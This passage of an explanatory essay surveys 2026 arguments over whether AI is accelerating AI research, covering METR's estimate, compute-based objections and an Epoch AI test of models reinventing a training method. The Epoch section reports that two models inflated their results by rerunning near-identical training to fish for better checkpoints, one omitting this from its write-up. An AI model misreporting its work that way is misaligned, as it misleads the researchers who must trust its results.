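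Part of the public case also depends on models that outsiders can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that one could argue from released models alone that capabilities jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise rose at the old rate. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes that argument much harder to defend.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. The policy defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

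The most serious objection concerning that cause is nostalgebraist's argument that if reasoning training caused OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, the same method arriving later could have caused Anthropic's in late 2025. METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI help probably contributed in late 2025. Its 80 percent figure, which it calls a guess, applies to the current acceleration.

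Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that researchers need compute for experiments as well as for training the final model. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Labor here includes work by both people and AI. Doubling labor alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both labor and compute makes it twice as fast. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong reason to give them more compute too. Tadepalli counts that increase in compute separately and puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

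The two shares partly measure different things. If Anthropic bought more research compute because AI help had made that compute more useful, the extra progress depended on both and can be credited to either. The distinction matters more for policy. By this formula, halving research compute would slow progress by 27 percent, and Tadepalli favors rules that restrict research compute. The estimate is consistent with Barnett's result, since a limit could slow research considerably while leaving most individual methods within reach.

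Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reasons that only labor growth had accelerated at Anthropic, so a doubling of the pace of progress rules out the view that extra labor achieves little without extra compute. If research compute also grew faster, as Tadepalli argues, the evidence against that view is weaker. Davidson adds that a compute bottleneck could still appear later and that the feedback loop from automated research might not accelerate. Even then, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.

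### Asking models to invent a training method

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether models can find new methods by themselves. Its test case was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent post-training technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper that introduced SDPO. Each had 3,000 GPU hours but no internet access, and had to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing baseline.

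On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement. But it slowed training, and comparing scores after similar amounts of time reduced the figure to 15 percent. Even this gain seems to have come from older methods that Sol had access to. Fable's technique brought no real improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a high score by chance more likely. Fable described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol left them out of its own. A person would therefore have to check every result, which reduces the time such agents save.

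Newer models did better but had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without naming it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, so these models had trouble both thinking of a good idea and carrying it out.

The test covers only one invention, and it doesn't contradict METR's findings. AI can greatly speed up research by writing code and running experiments for people who supply the ideas. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), which presents two case studies, points out that most tests of AI researchers cover narrow tasks with results that are easy to check. METR's estimate likewise concerns well-specified tasks. A model that doubles the speed of such work may still contribute little to a discovery like the Transformer, where researchers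 first had to decide what was worth trying.
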